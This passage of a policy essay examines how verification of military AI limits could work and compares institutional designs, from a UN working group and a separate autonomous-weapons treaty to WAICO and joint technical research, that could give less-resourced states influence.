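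The American-Soviet talks of 1978 and 1979 on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, even though they were held behind closed doors between only two countries with expert staff. Such a ban is hard to verify because peaceful equipment can resemble a weapon, as a net for collecting space debris resembles one for capturing a satellite. The Soviet side repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The American side refused but struggled to suggest how Moscow could check that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would reveal too many secrets.

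Software is even harder to count. Two drones may be identical except that one waits for an operator's approval before it attacks, and an update could remove that wait after inspectors leave. A program, unlike a missile, can be copied in seconds without a factory, and the original stays where it was. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* adds that software can leak or be stolen over the internet. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Researchers can partly examine the inside of an AI model, but not yet well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

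A rule requiring human approval for attacks would therefore need evidence from several sources. Weapons could keep a tamper-proof record of who approved each strike and what that person saw. Inspectors could test a sample of weapons running the same software that soldiers use. Neither method is foolproof. An army could hand over the records of some strikes and claim to have lost others, and honest records would reveal its targets, tactics and mistakes. The number of drones, their range and their explosive load are easier to check, but limits on those would not show whether a human was making the decisions.

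The computing power used to train models is more visible. Daley works through a hypothetical deal in which China and the United States tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical office would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The deal would warn each side about the other's large training runs but would not stop them. It would be worth having only if neither side expected a short lead to become permanent.

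Even this modest deal could set off a cycle of distrust. The records that show whether a training run was too large may also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips or how its best laboratory works. If a government restricts the records to protect these secrets, the other side has more doubts, and domestic opponents of the deal use them to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't solve this, because it finds secrets in the records as well as violations. The threshold would also go out of date, since developers keep learning to get the same ability from less training, and some abilities come from using more computing power for each answer after training is finished.

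Daley recommends testing the monitoring methods jointly before governments fix their positions. This would follow the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked under the disarmament conference in Geneva and spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used the results in the test ban treaty. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the group, and Swedish scientists chaired it. A state that has the scientists can evidently contribute to the technical side of arms control without owning the weapon.

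### Whose cooperation each limit needs

China and the United States could agree by themselves to keep AI out of launch decisions, to report accidents involving autonomous ships, or to give notice of certain tests. Other countries would benefit, but these agreements would work without their help.

The same two governments could begin giving notice of large training runs, but Daley says that a real system would also need the states that host chips, cloud services and other training capacity. Otherwise a company could divide one run among data centres in several countries and keep each part below the threshold for notice. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, so the Malaysian government might have to require records from data centres in Johor and let someone check them. Malaysia could reasonably want a say in what those records contained.

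Keeping autonomous weapons from armed groups would take the most cooperation, because a militia needs only one willing seller or one army that guards its stores badly. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, Anews reported. Producers would have to license exports, transit states would have to search cargo, and buyers would have to account for their stocks. These measures would require customs officers and storekeepers in many countries, but few would require anyone to read secret code. The kind of assistance that attracted states to environmental treaties would help countries with very small budgets do this work.

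### Where the tradeoff still holds

The strongest remaining case for a tradeoff between open membership and strong rules involves reluctant states with a veto. Adding such a state weakens an agreement if all members must accept the same rule and the new member wants a weaker one than the others do. Excluding that state makes sense only if the rule is still worth having without its participation.

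This describes Russia in Geneva much better than it describes Sierra Leone. Most non-aligned and less-resourced states wanted more than the November text contained, so excluding them would not have made it stricter. Excluding Russia, Israel and the United States might have, but the rules are meant to restrain those states' weapons. The case for starting small therefore works best when the founders agree with each other, which the major military powers do not. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, sees a role for "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" in settling norms, even if global governance becomes more fragmented. Chesterman worries that this takes time that other people may not have.

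A large membership also makes monitoring less secure, because each additional government that reads a data centre's records might leak them. This is a stronger reason to limit who sees the records than to limit who votes on the rules for inspections, since a delegate can decide what inspectors should look for without seeing what they find.

A harder problem is that more participants add more subjects to the agenda, as happened with funding in the biological weapons talks and with India's demand for a disarmament deadline in the test ban talks. If two nuclear powers were ready to compare how they test early-warning software, a hundred other governments asking for disarmament in return could end the discussion between them.

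Extra demands do not always weaken the core of a treaty. Non-aligned states won concessions in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that left its central ban intact, but the superpowers made them because they needed votes. Nuclear powers meeting to compare their software would not need votes from other states, so states that wanted to join would probably have to leave their other demands for another meeting. That would be a real concession, because linking issues is often their only leverage.

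## Which institutions could give these states more influence?

A less-resourced state often brings only its vote to a negotiation, so the forum's rules matter more to it than to a nuclear power. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Those that could affect weapons range from a majority vote at the UN in New York to a contract clause that a single defence ministry can write.

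### Voting in the General Assembly

The General Assembly could replace its yearly resolution on military AI with a working group open to all 193 members. The group would draft rules and vote on disputed passages, so no state could veto the result. This arrangement would suit small states because they all have missions in New York, though two or three weeks of drafting a year would take up a lot of one diplomat's time.

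The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, came about partly in this way. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference in March 2013. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But Russia never joined the treaty, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

Supporters would have to write majority voting into the working group's mandate. The General Assembly's last working group on cyber security was open to every state but worked by consensus, probably because few governments saw much use in cyber rules that the main cyber powers had rejected. Diplomats would make the same argument against majority voting on military AI.

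A vote also cannot force states to attend. The United States stayed away from the June 2026 exchange in Geneva, and if the armies that use targeting software were absent from a working group, it would have to rely on press reports to write its rules. The group could still ask states to publish how they review targets, so that outsiders could compare the answers.

### A separate treaty on autonomous weapons

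The expert group has until 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. If it fails, willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines. Brazil, Chile and Mexico openly raised this possibility in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

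Since the November conference, the public calls for another route seem to have come from outside governments. On the day the conference ended, Løvold (2026) concluded in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Løvold works for Lex International, which funds campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. The Red Cross committee also urged states to find another way but did not name a forum. No government appears to have offered to host a conference.

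In 2022, Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty process with majority votes on procedure and substance, a firm deadline, and participation by UN agencies and campaigners. States could use an existing voting rule. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a treaty conference adopts its text by two thirds of the states present and voting unless the same majority chooses another rule.

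The number of states that would attend is less certain. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 states that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. By September, only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate from the Expert group's text. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that at least 50 were calling for a strict timetable. Support shrinks as the request becomes more specific, but 50 states would be enough to start.

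Negotiating a separate treaty might not take more of a small delegation's time than the talks it replaced. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* reports that the seven states that wanted negotiations inside the Convention had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, while Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days over two years. The final conference on landmines lasted three weeks and the one on cluster munitions lasted two, though both followed preparatory meetings in several capitals.

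The United States, Russia and Israel could not block such a treaty, but they could ignore it. It could still affect their exports if it barred members from buying weapons that broke its rules. Supporters could prepare now instead of waiting for 2028. Opponents in Geneva currently lose nothing by delaying, but they would risk losing control of the text if supporters announced a date for an outside conference.

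### A framework treaty with later protocols

A framework treaty sets out general duties and regular meetings, and its members add detailed rules later. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer required little beyond research and cooperation. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals. China and India stayed out until rich countries offered to pay for substitutes. In 1990 they won a fund whose committee has equal numbers of rich and developing countries. Members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others, and the new limits then bind all members.

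The same voting rule in a treaty on military AI would give less-resourced states power over the details. The treaty could begin with steps that many governments already accept, such as legal reviews and reports of accidents, and add a protocol on targeting software once states understood that software better. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that states may agree on more than they realise because the debate treats anything short of a ban as failure.

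The danger of starting with a framework is that the detailed rules never follow. Negotiators at the November conference considered a "framework protocol" on the Friday afternoon, and Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what it was, since the Weapons Convention is already a framework treaty with five protocols. Overnight it became an ordinary protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2:00 a.m., but both had been removed by 3:30. A framework on military AI would be safer with at least one finished protocol attached from the start.

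The Council of Europe adopted a binding framework treaty on AI in 2024 and opened it to non-European countries. The treaty covers the whole life of an AI system but excludes national defence, so states would need a separate treaty for military AI.

### An agreement among the leading powers

China and the United States announced an AI dialogue on 26 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. If the dialogue led to an agreement on reporting accidents with military AI, for example, other states would have no part in writing it. They could gain some influence afterwards if the agreement required public yearly reports, let any state join, and created a review conference at which every UN member could question the two countries. Attending would take a small state only a few days every five years.

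The 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests, written by three powers, gave other states a similar opening. Any state could join, and a third of the members could call a conference to amend the treaty. Mexico, Indonesia and four other states used this right to force a conference in January 1991 on extending the ban to underground tests. Members voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to continue the work. The two votes against came from Britain and the United States, which as founders could each veto any amendment, so the proposal got no further.

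The founders of an AI agreement would very likely keep the same veto. Outsiders could embarrass the founders every few years, which has some value but would not change the text. Yet this is the only international design that starts with the armies whose conduct matters most. Other states should ask for reports and a review conference before the founders sign, while the founders may still want international approval.

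### Regional rules and contracts

Neighbouring states can make rules for themselves without waiting for the United States or Russia. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. Two neighbours with armed drones on their shared border could similarly exchange their rules for approving strikes and examine the records together after an incident.

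African or Latin American governments could also declare a zone free of autonomous weapons that target people, and add a protocol for outside powers, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco did for its nuclear-weapon-free zone. This would be harder than it was for the Tlatelolco states in 1967, because outside governments supply and fly drones in several African wars. Breaches would also be hard to prove, as the drone attacks in Libya showed.

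Regional import rules might achieve more. A West African convention in force since 2009 bars members from importing small arms unless the regional bloc, ECOWAS, grants an exemption. Members have applied it unevenly, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the bloc in 2025. But a similar rule for AI could require every seller to accept the audit and incident clauses that Arguello recommends, so no ministry would have to negotiate for them alone. The rule would improve conduct only in the member states, because it would not cover the sellers' other customers.

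### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects their plants to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. An AI agency on this model could offer governments subsidised computing time, models and training. In return, members would let it check that data centres verified their customers' identities, that operators kept records of suspicious requests about germs or toxins, and that laboratories screened the DNA they made. The agency would deal with civilian AI, so it would do much more about chemical and biological risks than about drones.

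An international AI agency modeled on the IAEA could give weaker states a say over safeguards that companies now choose. Every IAEA member has one vote in the agency's annual conference, and 35 members sit on the board that supervises its work. States without nuclear weapons outnumber nuclear-armed states in both, although the board reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

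Many developing countries distrust the nuclear precedent. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some suspected "AI safety" was a way to keep AI from them and compared it to nuclear non-proliferation.

They have good grounds for this suspicion. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the treaty's five nuclear powers open only the plants they choose. IAEA members must fund inspections through the regular budget, but technical aid depends mainly on voluntary contributions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its main restriction on nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the treaty. States that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got the same access only by accepting stricter inspections.

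An AI agency would also have less to offer than the IAEA did, because governments can already download good models for free. It would mainly offer computing power, and whoever hosts the computers can cut off a customer within minutes. To be credible, the agency would need its own data centres or prepaid computing time, and would need to apply the same safeguards in California and Hangzhou as in Kampala. The American and Chinese governments have little reason to agree to that, and either could cripple the agency by refusing to supply it.

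### China's world AI organisation

China has already founded an organisation that offers developing countries access to AI, though without inspections. This is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the agreement had 38 signatories, none in the G7 or the European Union.

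Few of them have approved or accepted the agreement. China was the first to approve it, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia accepted it on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it may have confused the two.

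Any state can join WAICO, and each member has one vote in its council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. But Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS countries, points out in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. The WAICO agreement does not provide for a permanent independent scientific body, a limit on any one donor's share of the funding or a public register of contributions. A secretariat in Shanghai could easily come to depend on Chinese funds and experts.

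Members could get practical help. Beijing has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. Sytnik contrasts these offers with the UN, which can agree on principles but does not distribute chips or cloud computing.

WAICO covers only civilian AI, so it cannot regulate targeting software or drones. It plans to coordinate technical standards, which might eventually cover safeguards on models with chemical or biological abilities. Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. The plan is also hard to reconcile with a November 2025 report by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, which called for a global framework centred on the UN.

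Joining WAICO may also strain a state's relations with the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement the following month. According to Sytnik, the United States has drafted a warning that states belonging to both could lose their place in the American coalition.

### Learning to check together

Joint research gives a state influence through what its specialists know. The best example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed the monitoring for the nuclear test ban. When it began work in 1976, a complete ban was still a long way off. It studied how seismic stations around the world could share data, so that any government could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Its scientists came from NATO, the Soviet bloc, and neutral and developing countries. Their mandate excluded the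 politically sensitive question of whether the network would be good enough to verify a ban, so governments could take part without committing themselves to a treaty.

The group learned largely through trials. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent in measurements, mainly over the network that weather services used. In 1991, a second trial sent full recordings to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Four centres proved cumbersome, so the group redesigned the system around one near Washington and started a third trial in January 1995. The test ban treaty's network of 170 seismic stations grew out of that trial and later recorded all six North Korean tests.

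A developing country could contribute to the research with one seismologist and a station it also used to study earthquakes. Formal negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War, so the research did not bring about the ban. But it gave negotiators a tested design, and they finished the treaty in less than three years.

Inspecting nuclear warheads is more like inspecting AI, because the inspector must check something without learning how it works. Britain and Norway started working on this problem in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway learn to make a warhead, and forbids Norway to seek such help. They therefore swapped roles in a 2009 exercise. Norway played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a weapon, British specialists played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

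The two countries also built an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container. It shows a green light if the contents match the owner's declaration and a red light if they do not. The inspector never sees the measurements. Each side might suspect the other of tampering, so they designed the device together from simple parts that both could examine.

Sweden and the United States joined Britain and Norway for a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. A separate partnership, which the United States and NTI launched in 2014, has brought in more than 25 countries, including Indonesia and Jordan. No government has yet used these methods to verify warhead destruction under a treaty, so they have not affected arsenals. But they have given specialists from non-nuclear states practical knowledge of how to carry out an inspection.

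An AI equivalent could begin with an experiment on human control. Officers from about ten armies would review targets that a program had proposed from invented footage, including some that were deliberately wrong. Researchers would give the officers five seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes per target and count how many of the wrong ones they caught. No army would have to reveal its own software, and negotiators would get evidence on how much time a person needs to review a target meaningfully before approving it.

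A second project could test a sealed recorder for drones. Engineers from a country that makes drones and one that buys them would build it together, and a third team would try to alter its records. A checking program would report only whether a person had approved each attack after seeing the target, much as the information barrier shows only a coloured light. Kenya could play the drone producer and Britain the inspector.

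UNIDIR's new research centre would be a natural host because it already has funding from all five permanent members of the Security Council. A participating state would need one engineer or psychologist, who could do much of the work from home. The mandate should copy the seismologists' mandate and leave governments to decide whether the methods are good enough for a treaty.

Military AI would still be harder to monitor than nuclear tests, because other countries can detect an explosion's seismic waves without permission, while the record of a drone strike stays with the army that carried it out. A software update could also make a tested recorder obsolete within months. The research would mainly improve the text of future rules, and would change conduct only if armies agreed to install the recorders.

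### What these states can bargain with

Some less-resourced states have things that AI powers want, including minerals, sites for data centres and orders for weapons. No government seems to have withheld any of these to change the rules on military AI.

They have used minerals for other purposes. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make companies build smelters there. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price. Neither country demanded anything related to weapons. China's restrictions on rare-earth metals did affect technology rules in 2025. That November, China suspended new limits as part of a truce in which the United States suspended an export rule aimed at Chinese firms. But China also dominates the refining of these metals, which gives it far more power over buyers than a country that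 only mines ore.

Uranium is the best precedent for using a mineral to limit weapons. Since 1977 Australia has sold it only to countries that promise to use it peacefully and accept inspections of it. Nuclear powers have agreed to these terms, but they could keep the promise easily because they had other uranium for their weapons. A seller of cobalt would also struggle to track the cobalt through a refinery and a battery factory into a drone.

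Data centre sites are valuable as long as companies cannot easily build elsewhere. Malaysia could ask operators in Johor to report military customers, but the United States controls the chips and can make them harder to get. New Zealand faced a similar imbalance in 1985, when it refused a visit by an American warship because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear-armed ships, and the United States suspended its defence commitment the following year.

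Market power has worked better when large countries used it together. China and India won the ozone fund because their growing refrigerator production would have undone much of the treaty's benefit. Few poor countries matter as much to AI companies. In arms sales, the seller usually sets the conditions on use.

Votes have the clearest record of giving these states influence in weapons talks. Non-aligned states used them to win changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when the superpowers needed a large majority. Votes also confer legitimacy, which a small group of states might want for an agreement it wrote alone. But a government that expects to ignore the result, as Russia does with most proposals on military AI, won't concede much to gain votes or legitimacy.

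A country that acts alone bears the whole loss of an investment or an ally, while every country benefits from a better rule. States would risk less by attaching modest conditions to deals they already want, and by agreeing on those conditions with their neighbours first. Kazakhstan, which has ties to both the American and the Chinese camps, may soon find out how much a mineral-rich state can ask for. So far it has sought access and investment, not limits on weapons.

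### The designs compared

Governments could pursue several of these designs at once, but a ministry with two people on disarmament would have to choose.

| Design | Who sits | How it decides | What it produces | Cost to a small state | Who can block it | Stage it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly working group | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, if its mandate says so | Recommendations or a draft treaty | Two or three weeks a year in New York | No single state, but armies can stay away | Agenda and text |
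| Separate treaty on autonomous weapons | Willing states | Two-thirds vote | A treaty that binds its members | Several conferences abroad | Nobody, but the main producers can stay out | Decision |
| Framework treaty with protocols | All states that join | Two thirds, with majorities of both rich and developing members | General duties, then detailed rules | Yearly meetings for decades | Either group of members | Text and decision |
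| Small-group agreement with a review conference | A few powers at first, others later | Founders must all agree | Reports and a few limits | A few days every five years | Any founder | Conduct |
| Regional rules and contracts | Neighbours, or one ministry and its supplier | Agreement among them | Zones, import rules, audit rights | Low, but needs legal and technical advice | Suppliers that refuse the terms | Conduct, locally |
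| AI agency on the atomic model | All members, with a smaller board | Votes | Access to computing in return for safeguards | Staff to apply safeguards and receive inspectors | Governments and companies that control the chips | Conduct, for civilian models |
| WAICO | 38 signatories so far; open to all | Consensus, then two thirds | Training, projects and standards for civilian AI | Yearly dues and possible American displeasure | More than a third of members; China in practice | Agenda, for civilian AI only |
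| Joint technical research | Any state that sends a specialist | Agreed reports | Tested ways to check compliance | One or two specialists | Armies and companies that withhold cooperation | Text, and later conduct |
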